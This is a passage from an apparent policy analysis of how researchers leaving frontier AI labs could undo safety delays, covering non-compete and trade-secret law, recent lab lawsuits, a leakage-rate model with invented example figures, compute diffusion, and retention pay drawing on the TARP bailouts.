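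The third difference is time, which may lead the studies to understate what a non-compete can do. Marx, Singh and Fleming knew only that a move happened between two patents, so they dated it to the midpoint. Reinmuth and Rockall measured effects over five years. Neither method can detect that a researcher joined a rival six months later than planned. That delay hardly matters in a field where knowledge stays valuable for a decade, but most of the secrets a researcher at a frontier lab knows may lose their value in that time.

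Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson (2003) studied what happened after biotechnology companies listed on the stock market or were sold, when staff often have both money and a reason to leave. More new firms appeared nearby in states that they classed as weak enforcers of non-competes. The list used for Michigan came from their classification, so both have the same problem. But Sorenson later got similar results when he classed only California and North Dakota as weak. In California, no non-compete would stop staff at San Francisco's AI labs from starting competitors after a stock market listing makes them rich. If the biotechnology pattern holds, a listing will lead some of them to found companies within a few years, whatever happens to the lab's training schedule.

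### The cost to safety research

The evidence leans against strict enforcement for a government that wants more invention. The 32% drop in patenting in young fields would be a serious loss in most industries, but an owner who wants to slow the most dangerous capability work might welcome a similar drop in research on recursive self-improvement.

Non-competes don't distinguish between safety and capabilities research, so a DeepMind researcher who wants to join a rival's alignment team may have to wait as long as one who wants to lead its next pretraining run. If Jan Leike had worked for OpenAI in London under a one-year non-compete, he could not have started at Anthropic within weeks of leaving. His old team had lost its support, so one of the field's leading alignment researchers might have had no lab to work in for that year.

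Safety research may still suffer less than capability research, because labs publish more of it and some safety researchers can continue their work at a university or non-profit that their non-compete doesn't cover. But research on supervising the most capable models often requires access to those models, which only a few employers can offer. Every published estimate of how non-competes affect invention counts all patents in a field together, so they can't be used to tell whether strict enforcement would slow dangerous work more than safety research.

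## What does trade-secret law stop?

Trade-secret law limits what information researchers can use in a new job, so it still matters in California, where non-competes are void.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because rivals don't know it and can't easily discover it. An unreleased architecture can qualify. *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists three violations: acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly; disclosing it without the owner's consent; and using it without consent. A lab that discovers the same method through its own experiments does not violate the Act.

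The Act doesn't cover general skill, so a researcher who has learned to tell when a failing training run will recover can use that ability anywhere. But a secret stays protected when someone memorises it. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington State's Supreme Court held that former insurance staff could be liable for using client information they remembered, just as if they had taken a written list. A researcher who recites a secret architecture to a rival could be liable in the same way. In practice files matter more, because copying them usually leaves a record, unlike a conversation at the new job.

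English courts give departing employees a little more freedom. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager started a rival business selling chicken from vans, using prices and delivery routes he knew from his old job. The Court of Appeal held that a former employee may use ordinary confidential information he remembers, but not trade secrets. A DeepMind architecture would almost certainly be a trade secret, but much of what a researcher there learns day to day might not be.

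### When can a court block a new job?

Some American courts have kept people out of a job because they thought the person could not do it without using a former employer's secrets. The leading case on this doctrine, called inevitable disclosure, is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. A federal appeals court, applying Illinois law, upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months. The court thought he could hardly make decisions about Gatorade and Snapple without relying on PepsiCo's plans, and it doubted his candour about the move. The same reasoning would also apply to a pretraining lead who knows the design of a lab's next model.

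A California appeals court rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). A sales executive had left one lock maker for another, and his old employer argued that he would inevitably use its secrets. The court said that accepting this argument would give the employer a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge may forbid actual or threatened misuse of a secret but may not stop a person from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to practice their profession, such as California's. So a lab in San Francisco can ask a judge to make a former researcher return files or to bar the researcher from a particular project, but it needs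 evidence of actual or threatened misuse.

### Eight departures from xAI

xAI tested these limits after losing eight people to OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It first sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of taking trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement, breaking a state law on computer access, and fraud. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports that, by xAI's account, he copied company documents on the day that about $7 million from his xAI shares became available to him, and resigned three days later. xAI also says he admitted it in a handwritten document.

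Within five days of the complaint, the court temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Such an order comes close to what the federal Act forbids, but Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports.

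In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. Judge Rita Lin went through the allegations about each leaver in January 2026, in a tentative opinion that she gave the two sides before a hearing:

- Li allegedly downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, but he never worked there.
- Jimmy Fraiture allegedly copied source code to a personal device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started. Nothing indicated that he used it at OpenAI.
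- A finance executive reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to certify something as he left, which people do for many reasons.
- Two people allegedly shared information with an outsider, but xAI had not shown that it was a trade secret or that they did so as part of their work for OpenAI.
- One person allegedly tried to get into xAI's information and failed.
- xAI described no specific act by the other two.

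An employer is liable for a recruit's theft if it encouraged the theft, or if the recruit later used the secret at work for the employer's benefit. Lin found neither and dismissed the case on 24 February, but let xAI try again. She declined to infer that Fraiture had used the code because a company would then risk a lawsuit whenever it hired someone who had secretly taken files (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). She added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026).

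xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

### Why the interview was not enough

xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI wanted him for his work on reinforcement learning, an area where it was behind, so asking him to present a past project amounted to asking for secrets. Lin rejected this on 15 June in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. Asking candidates about their work is a routine part of hiring, she wrote, and companies would otherwise risk liability every time they did it. xAI had no facts to suggest that OpenAI asked for its proprietary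 methods.

xAI also argued that the interviewers must have realised they were hearing secrets, because Li's slides covered training recipes and which methods had worked best, and the first page was marked "confidential". Lin pointed out that xAI had not filed the slides or alleged that Li displayed them. The interviewers could have taken the label to mean that his job search was confidential. They might also have had no way to tell a trade secret from information that was merely sensitive. Li had invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he shared secrets with OpenAI, but even if he had, that wouldn't show that OpenAI knew what they were.

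Lin also held that a company acquires a secret under the Act only through active conduct, not merely by hearing it, and this reason could matter more in future cases. A rival that didn't ask for secrets could therefore learn a lab's training recipe in an interview without breaking the law, but it would still be liable if it used the recipe knowing it was secret. The ruling came before either side had to produce its evidence, and it doesn't bind other judges.

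xAI's suit against Li is separate, and in March 2026 the company still hoped to get evidence from it to use against OpenAI. Li is also under federal criminal investigation, and the FBI searched his home the day before xAI sued. In the autumn of 2025 Lin ordered him to give evidence but let him refuse individual questions that might incriminate him. His refusals can count against him in the civil case, but they don't prove xAI's claims. Beck Reed Riden observes that the order keeping Li out of OpenAI also weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because he couldn't use xAI's information in a job he never started.

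### How would a lab prove use?

Even if xAI had cleared this first stage, it would have had to show that a stolen file affected OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden attributes much of the difficulty to developers' incomplete understanding of how their own models work. But a court could tell from OpenAI's training code and experiment logs whether the company had adopted a particular method, without understanding the model. The harder problem is that a plaintiff may need those records to survive a motion to dismiss but usually can't see them until afterward.

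Plaintiffs sometimes overcome this by showing that a rival moved implausibly fast. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the former chief executive of WeRide, a self-driving car company, had helped to start a competitor that demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the judge issued a preliminary injunction. This argument could work against a neolab that matched its founders' old employer within weeks, but it would be much weaker against OpenAI or Google, which already release better models every few months.

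### Cases built on copied files

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, naming OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, and an engineer, Chang Liu, both formerly at Apple. The suit also accuses OpenAI itself of encouraging candidates to study confidential material before interviews and to bring components to "show-and-tell" sessions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denies wanting anyone's secrets. It published messages that it says show Apple staff asking Liu for help with files after he left, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

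Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said hiring them is legal in California, but taking confidential documents and using them would be a problem for OpenAI.

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to some of OpenAI's files and let it question three former employees. The next day he said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026). That order would be temporary and would not be a finding of theft. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI then offered not to use the information while the case continues. OpenAI also accuses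 a former employee of taking more than 100 of its files back to Apple, which says it found no evidence of this. The case concerns devices, not AI models, but it suggests that an employer's conduct during recruitment can decide whether a plaintiff gets to see its records.

*Waymo v. Uber* shows that buying a departing employee's start-up can expose the buyer to a trade-secret suit. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, downloaded about 14,000 files before he resigned in January 2016 and founded Otto. Uber bought Otto that August. Waymo sued Uber, and in May 2017 the judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors that the files described. Uber fired him that month, then settled during the trial in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret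 theft and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in 2021. A large AI lab that buys a start-up lab takes on the same risk if the start-up's founders brought files with them.

The criminal case closest to frontier AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and computing clusters while starting an AI company in China. He pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google began to investigate in late 2023, about a year and a half after he started copying, which is longer than many AI secrets keep their value. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft.

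### Confidentiality and the right to report danger

Labs also have staff sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover information that isn't valuable enough to be a trade secret. These agreements can't prevent someone in California from using their general skills. Non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism, do even less to stop leakage, because a researcher can take know-how to a rival without criticising anyone. They mostly silence people who want to warn the public. OpenAI's old exit papers included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and leavers could not acknowledge that the promise existed. After an outcry in 2024, OpenAI released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

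A lab that tightens its secrecy rules has to leave room for several legal protections:

- The federal trade-secret Act protects anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
- California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.
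- California's Labor Code protects employees more generally when they report suspected law-breaking to the authorities.
- British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, including DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism to that extent.

None of these clearly protects a researcher who shares a secret with an outside evaluator such as METR. The researchers whom OpenAI fired in September 2026 deny sharing any secrets, but others with similar concerns would have to guess what they may tell an evaluator. A lab could remove that uncertainty by naming evaluators whom staff may speak to, which would do the lab little harm if the evaluators also promised secrecy.

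### Which know-how does the law reach?

| What a researcher takes | Does the law protect it? | Could the old lab prove misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Code, documents or weights | Yes | Often, though proving that the new employer used them is harder |
| A secret architecture, remembered | Yes | Rarely, unless messages or training records reveal it |
| Data recipes and settings that work at full size | Yes, if not generally known | Rarely, without the rival's records |
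| Which ideas failed | Often | Almost never |
| Skill in running experiments, and judgement | No | Not applicable |
| Knowing which former colleagues are good | Mostly not | Not applicable |

Knowledge of which ideas failed is the hardest trade secret to protect, because the only sign that a rival has misused it is an experiment the rival didn't run. The judge in *Waymo v. Uber* questioned whether an engineer could be expected to forget such knowledge before taking a new job.

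Trade-secret law can stop a researcher who leaves over a training delay from taking the lab's code, and it gives a careful rival good reason to refuse that code. It does little to stop the researcher from using secrets they remember, and it doesn't stop them from using their skills. A rival that hires the researcher without asking for secrets can use those skills to carry out the training run that the old lab postponed.

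## How much of a safety constraint can departures undo?

The law lets researchers take their skills to a rival and, in practice, much of what they remember. An owner who imposes a safety rule therefore needs to know how much of its effect survives the departures it causes. Economists have the same problem with carbon prices. They divide the extra emissions abroad by the emissions that the price prevents at home, and call the result the leakage rate. The version for AI is:

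leakage rate = capability work gained at unconstrained developers because of the constraint ÷ capability work forgone at the constrained developer

If departures undo 0% of a safety constraint, none of the work it prevented at the original developer goes ahead elsewhere. At 100%, all of that work goes ahead elsewhere, and the constraint has changed only who does it. The figure can exceed 100% if the people who leave get more done at their new employers than they would have at the old one.

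### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has 1,000 researchers, and a safety rule requires it to move 200 of them off capability work, so it loses 200 researcher-years of that work each year. Normally 10% of its researchers leave each year, but under the rule 15% leave, which is 50 more people. Of those 50, 20 go to universities, non-profits or other industries, and 30 join unconstrained labs.

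Each of the 30 adds 0.5 to 1.5 researcher-years of work a year. The low figure applies if the rival would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, and the high figure applies if the rival could not otherwise have filled the job and the recruit makes its other staff more productive. Together the 30 add 15 to 45 researcher-years a year, so the leakage rate is 7.5% to 22.5%.

If their know-how also spares the new employers 60 researcher-years of trial and error, or two for each person who moves, the gain rises to between 75 and 105 researcher-years and the rate to between 37.5% and 52.5%. The know-how adds 30 percentage points to the rate, while the recruits' own work adds at most 22.5.

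| Input | Value in the example | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work forgone | 200 researcher-years a year | Anthropic has given rough numbers of reassigned staff, but not the work lost |
| Ordinary departures | 10% a year | Rough estimates from hiring data: 7% to 11% at Anthropic, about 20% at OpenAI |
| Departures under the rule | 15% a year | Nothing |
| Extra leavers who join unconstrained labs | 60% | Nothing for people who leave over a rule |
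| Work that each one adds | 0.5 to 1.5 researcher-years | Nothing |
| Trial and error that know-how saves | 60 researcher-years | Nothing |

Zeki's figures for Google DeepMind come closest to a check on the fourth row. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, but those people left for various reasons.

### Long rules and short ones

The result also depends on who leaves. If all 50 extra leavers come from the 200 people the lab moved to safety work, safety work gains 150 people instead of 200, a loss that the leakage rate doesn't include. If they all come from the 800 who still do capability work, and the lab doesn't replace them, the lab gives up 250 researcher-years of capability work instead of 200. The leakage rate then falls to 6–18% before counting know-how.

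Departures add up while a rule lasts. If 30 extra people join unconstrained labs every year, 90 will have moved by the third year, and their work alone would offset 22.5% to 67.5% of the work forgone that year. The true figure would be lower, because some of them would have moved by then anyway and because the people most bothered by the rule probably leave early.

Departures can also undo a large share of a short constraint. Moving 200 people off capability work for six weeks forgoes about 23 researcher-years. If five people join rivals because of it and each adds one researcher-year over the following year, they offset about 22% of the forgone work. A short delay should annoy fewer people, though, so it may cause no departures at all.

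A safety constraint can also hold back less work than it appears to. A commenter on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time and chips for further training. If so, the pause held back less capability work than its length suggests, and any departures it caused would undo a larger share of its effect.

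### What recruits can do without their old lab's chips

A rival gets less from a recruit if it lacks the compute to use what the recruit knows. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a simple model of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An AI model's performance depends on the lab's compute budget and on its algorithmic efficiency, the performance it gets from each unit of compute. When algorithms improve, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The developers with the most compute also reach a higher level than before, so they tend to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

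Researchers who leave a lab take its algorithmic efficiency with them, but not its compute. Suppose a constrained lab and a large rival each have 10 units of compute, and a neolab has 1. The constrained lab has a secret technique that doubles the work each unit can do, which gives it the equivalent of 20 units. If a researcher takes the technique to the large rival, the rival also gets the equivalent of 20 units and catches up, but if the researcher takes it to the neolab, the neolab gets the equivalent of only 2.

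*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a neolab with a tenth of a rival's compute is in the same position as one with equal compute but algorithms about 27 months behind, and the secret technique makes up eight of those months. A pretraining researcher who joins a neolab such as Discovery Loop therefore does less to advance the frontier than one who joins OpenAI or Google.

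Even at a large rival, a recruit's experiments compete with everyone else's for chips. Where chips are scarce, the recruit probably adds closer to 0.5 researcher-years than 1.5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year. So most of the recent progress has come from added compute, which researchers can't take to a new job.

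A lab with limited compute can still build competitive models. Anthropic, in a policy paper that argues for protecting America's lead in chips, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models but concedes that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence. DeepSeek trained a competitive model with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget of leading American ones, and reported spending $5.6 million on the final run. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, that sum excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Know-how let DeepSeek save on the final run, but the company needed a lot of chips to acquire that know-how.

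### How much of a lead is there to lose?

Rivals can't gain much from a researcher's knowledge if they are only slightly behind. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he also writes that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index, which combines the results of many tests. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture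 assembly.

Some claims exaggerate how quickly competitors catch up with the best AI models. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that competitors can now match the best systems in weeks, citing GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Epoch AI's index scores GLM-5 at 146.6 and Opus 4.6 at 155.3, a gap slightly wider than the average between open and closed models.

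Test scores can also make a rival's know-how look more advanced than it is. Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for Redwood Research, that developers probably trained open-weight models partly on the outputs of closed ones. Those developers' own methods may therefore be further behind than their models' scores are, so a recruit could have more to teach them.

Short leads also limit what a rule can achieve, even if nobody resigns. Suppose a constrained lab would reach a dangerous capability 12 weeks before its closest rival, and people who leave over a safety rule speed up the rival by two weeks. The table shows how long the rule postpones the capability's first appearance anywhere.

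| Length of the lab's delay | Postponement if nobody leaves | Postponement with departures |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

With the short delay, the constrained lab still gets there first, so departures undo none of the delay, although they narrow the lab's lead. With the long delay, ordinary competition undoes 14 of the 26 weeks, and departures undo another two. For an owner considering a long delay, rivals' own progress is therefore a bigger concern than resignations.

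The result is worse if the constrained lab was already behind. Its delay then doesn't postpone the capability's first appearance, while anyone who leaves to join the leader brings it forward. On this measure, the rule would do more harm than good even at a leakage rate of 10%.

Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. No public account links that loss to departures.

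### How long does a secret last?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a secret's shelf life, the time it stays useful to a rival, ranges from weeks to years. They don't estimate what the theft of any particular secret would cost.

Buck and Anders guess that a job inside a frontier lab is about as useful as being a well-connected outsider who can see 2.5 months into the future. Their estimate was close to the median view of the lab staff they asked. But they were judging how useful the information is for making AI safe, and for that purpose they rank algorithms and architecture as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. A rival would probably rank them near the top, so the secrets that matter most to a rival may give it a lead of more than 2.5 months.

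How well AI developers keep secrets varies a lot. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the main result of the DeepMind study that Arthur Mensch co-wrote, on dividing a compute budget between model size and training data, before DeepMind published it. Either the result had spread or several labs had found it separately. OpenAI kept the work behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic during that time, so a senior departure doesn't always spread a secret, though he worked on alignment and may not have known the details.

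If most secrets last only a few months, the 60 researcher-years in the worked example are hard to sustain. Each recruit would have most of their effect soon after arriving, and the rival would have to keep hiring to keep learning. Judgement also goes stale. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in March 2026 that outside a frontier lab his judgement would "inevitably start to drift", according to the newsletter post *All at One Company*. He joined a lab two months later. A researcher who moves straight between frontier labs avoids this problem, so leakage to large rivals should last longer than leakage to companies far from the frontier.

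### Why departures may matter little

Pilz and colleagues wrote in a 2023 footnote, without data, that advances in compute efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who switch companies, because labs had stopped publishing them. If that is right, ordinary job changes already carry most secrets, and each additional person who leaves mostly passes on what earlier leavers already have. Axios similarly describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem.

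The worked example shows how much repetition there could be. Suppose leavers are a random sample of the lab's 1,000 researchers, and 60% of ordinary leavers also join rivals. Without the rule, 60 people a year take the lab's know-how to rivals. With the rule, 90 do.

| Researchers who know a secret | Chance that at least one joins a rival, without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 99% |
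| 10 | 46% | 61% |

Extra departures make little difference to a widely shared secret, but they matter more for one that only ten people know, such as the architecture of an unreleased model. A lab that restricts who knows its most important secrets therefore slows background diffusion but makes each extra departure from that group more harmful. Some people who know a secret won't share it, since using it at the new lab would be illegal.

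Rivals can also learn from a lab without hiring its researchers, for example through distillation, and job changes will matter more if labs close those other routes. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which are starting to fall behind as a result. He gives no figures, and Epoch AI's latest estimate predates the autumn.

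Compute, short leads and repetition make 60 researcher-years look too high for the know-how of 30 extra people. Without the know-how term, the example gives a rate of 7.5% to 22.5%. A rate in that range seems more plausible than 50% for a rule that leads a moderate number of fairly typical researchers to leave. The range depends on the 15% departure rate, which is a guess and could be too high, since the best study of inventors in many states found that stricter non-competes didn't meaningfully drive people elsewhere.

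### Why a few departures may matter a lot

Real researchers, unlike the 30 people in the example, are not interchangeable. Suppose that three of the 30 direct AI agents so well that each does the work of 20 ordinary researchers, and that the other 27 add one researcher-year each. Together the 30 add 87 researcher-years, so the rate is 43.5% instead of 15%. Labs already compete hardest for the few people who know how to direct automated research, and in Michigan the better-connected inventors were the most likely to leave the state.

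Agents raise the leakage rate if they help departing researchers more than those the rule reassigns. That could well happen, since a rule that stops a large training run most frustrates those who wanted to run it. If agents instead double the output of every researcher at every lab, the work gained and the work forgone both double and the rate stays the same.

It is uncertain how far AI agents let a few people replace a large team. Anthropic says its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Scientific American. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because much of it may do little to improve the models. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is more relevant, and its researchers believe much of the gain comes from AI itself, WPXI reports. However, the estimate covers a company with thousands of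 staff, so it is weak evidence of what five people could do on their own.

Agents also need chips to run on. Pilz and colleagues expected that if AI speeds up research on algorithms and hardware, the developers with the most compute could run more and better automated workers and extend their lead. If so, automation should let a small team undermine a safety rule more at a large rival than at a neolab. A neolab could still do a lot with methods applied after pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these methods are cheap enough for small teams to use on models that anyone can download.

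Slashdot quotes Amodei as saying in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen method, unlike a stolen model, can improve every later model its new owner trains, but that a thief also needs compute, data and engineering talent to use it. A researcher who changes jobs brings some of that talent, and a large rival already has the compute, the data and other engineers.

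Buck and Anders expect the gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink for now, as competition makes labs release models sooner. They think it could become much larger near an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. A lab that was confident of its lead could keep its best models for its own research, and its staff would know far more than anyone outside. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The faster models improve, the more progress each month of inside knowledge covers. A departing researcher could then take more to a new employer than today, just when an owner would most want the safety constraint to hold.

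Departures can also undo a rule completely if they lead the lab to drop it. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. A lab that was also losing its best pretraining researchers would have a strong reason to end a delay early. Its managers might even shorten the delay because they feared resignations, and a count of departures would miss that effect.

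## What can an owner of only some developers do about departures?

Managers may cut a safety delay short because they fear resignations, so an owner who wants the delay to last has to plan for departures before imposing it. For example, a state fund that controls two frontier labs but has no say over the rest can make staying more attractive or leaving harder, and can try to bring the other labs under the same terms.

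Most of these options require control of the developer. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, holds on average about 1.5% of the shares of the world's listed companies and may not own more than 10% of the votes in any of them. A fund like that can vote at a lab's annual meeting but can't set its training schedule.

### Matching rivals' pay

An owner can legally match its rivals' pay, but most of the money would go to people who were staying anyway. Suppose again that a lab of 1,000 researchers loses 90 a year to unconstrained rivals, 30 of them because of a safety rule. If the owner paid every researcher an extra $1 million a year and kept all 30, it would spend about $33 million on each. It would also keep some of the other 60, which would lower the cost per person kept. If managers could tell that 20 of the 30 would come from a pretraining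 team of 100, paying only that team and keeping all 20 would cost $5 million for each of them. Rivals could then raise their own offers.

Matching equity is harder, because a lab that a state owns outright has no listed shares to give. The US Treasury faced a similar problem in 2009 at AIG, an insurer it had rescued and largely owned, whose managers thought its shares were nearly worthless. According to SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation* (2012), an audit by the rescue programme's watchdog, officials created a "phantom stock" whose value followed the book value of four healthy subsidiaries. AIG's chief executive objected that it would encourage some subsidiaries to keep hoarding cash. Only six people received it, and AIG went back to ordinary shares within two months.

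A state-owned lab could also issue phantom shares, but if their value followed the lab's own progress, a training delay would cut everyone's pay. The fund could instead tie their value to a basket of rival labs' share prices and cover the cost by holding those shares. Researchers would then lose nothing when their own lab paused. Profiting from rivals' success might hurt morale, but it would not give staff a financial reason to oppose the delay.

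Public owners often have pay principles that make it harder to keep researchers. The Norwegian government expects companies it owns to pay executives competitively without leading the market. Applying that principle to AI researchers would mean losing the few to whom rivals offer hundreds of millions of dollars.

NBIM's votes on Elon Musk's pay at Tesla show how a shareholder's principles on pay can conflict with keeping a key person. Musk wrote in January 2024 that unless he had about 25% of Tesla's votes, he would rather build AI and robotics products elsewhere. He could have done so at xAI, which he had founded the year before. NBIM voted against his pay package that June and against a new one, worth up to about $1 trillion, in November 2025. It objected to the size of the new award, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. Other shareholders approved both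 packages, so NBIM's votes did not cause him to leave. A fund that controlled Tesla and applied the same principles would have risked losing him.

### Did executives flee the bailed-out companies?

The US government came close to testing this in 2009. It had rescued hundreds of companies through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and seven needed so much help that the Treasury appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set the pay of the 25 highest-paid employees at each. He generally limited cash salaries to $500,000 and moved much of the remaining pay into shares that executives could sell only gradually. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) found that total pay for these groups fell by an average of 54.8% between 2008 and 2009.

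*Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg* (2010) reported that 84% of the executives in his first round of pay rulings, in October 2009, were still with their companies for the second round in March 2010, although many people had predicted an exodus. SIGTARP rounds the figure up to 85%.

| Company | Executives in the 2009 rulings | Left by the 2010 rulings | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 13 | 5 | 62% |
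| Chrysler | 25 | 2 | 92% |
| Chrysler Financial | 22 | 5 | 77% |
| General Motors | 22 | 2 | 91% |
| Ally | 22 | 2 | 91% |
| All five | 104 | 16 | 85% |

SIGTARP thought this rate meant little. The rate leaves out Bank of America and Citigroup, which had repaid their special assistance by then, and everyone who left before the first rulings. Five companies with 25 places each should have had 125 executives on the list, so 21 were missing, 12 of them at AIG. If all 21 had left because of the limits, the total loss would be 37 out of 125, or 30%. That is surely too high, since people were leaving failing companies for many reasons. But the rulings were only five months apart, and a company that keeps losing 15% of its top staff every five months loses about a third of them in a year. That is more than the one in five or so that OpenAI seems to lose.

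The weak job market probably kept some executives from leaving the bailed-out firms. *Despite Pay Limits, Executives Remain at Bailed-Out Firms* (Allen, 2010) mentions news reports that attributed their staying to the economy and loyalty. AI researchers in 2026 have a strong job market, so the bailouts aren't evidence that they would stay if their pay were halved.

A study by Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch has a better comparison group. It covered 263 listed banks that the government had approved for TARP money, 35 of which turned it down. Hayward (2012) reports that banks with higher-paid chief executives were more likely to refuse and that executive turnover was higher at the banks that accepted. Both groups had about the same lending and financial strength afterwards. The banks that accepted may have been weaker and readier to replace their managers, so the pay limits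 may not explain the whole difference in turnover.

Two other findings matter more to an owner. First, companies can leave the owner's control, just as people can leave a company. Bank of America and Citigroup repaid the government partly to escape Feinberg's pay limits, and then raised salaries and bonuses. A lab that dislikes a fund's safety terms could similarly look for an investor to buy the fund out. Second, managers used the threat of departures to bargain. SIGTARP found that the companies kept warning Feinberg that top people would quit, and that he approved packages of $5 million or more for 49 people over three years. Feinberg concluded that "some skepticism is warranted" about such warnings. An owner of AI labs should expect managers who dislike a delay to predict mass resignations, and should ask for departure figures by team before giving way.

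But pay limits may also discourage candidates and lead people who stay to do less, and a count of departures would miss both effects. AIG's chief executive told the auditors, "You don't always lose people, but you lose their hearts and minds." He had a reason to say this, because he wanted the limits removed. A General Motors executive said that some candidates for finance chief had declined interviews because of the pay rules.

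### Europe's cap on bankers' bonuses

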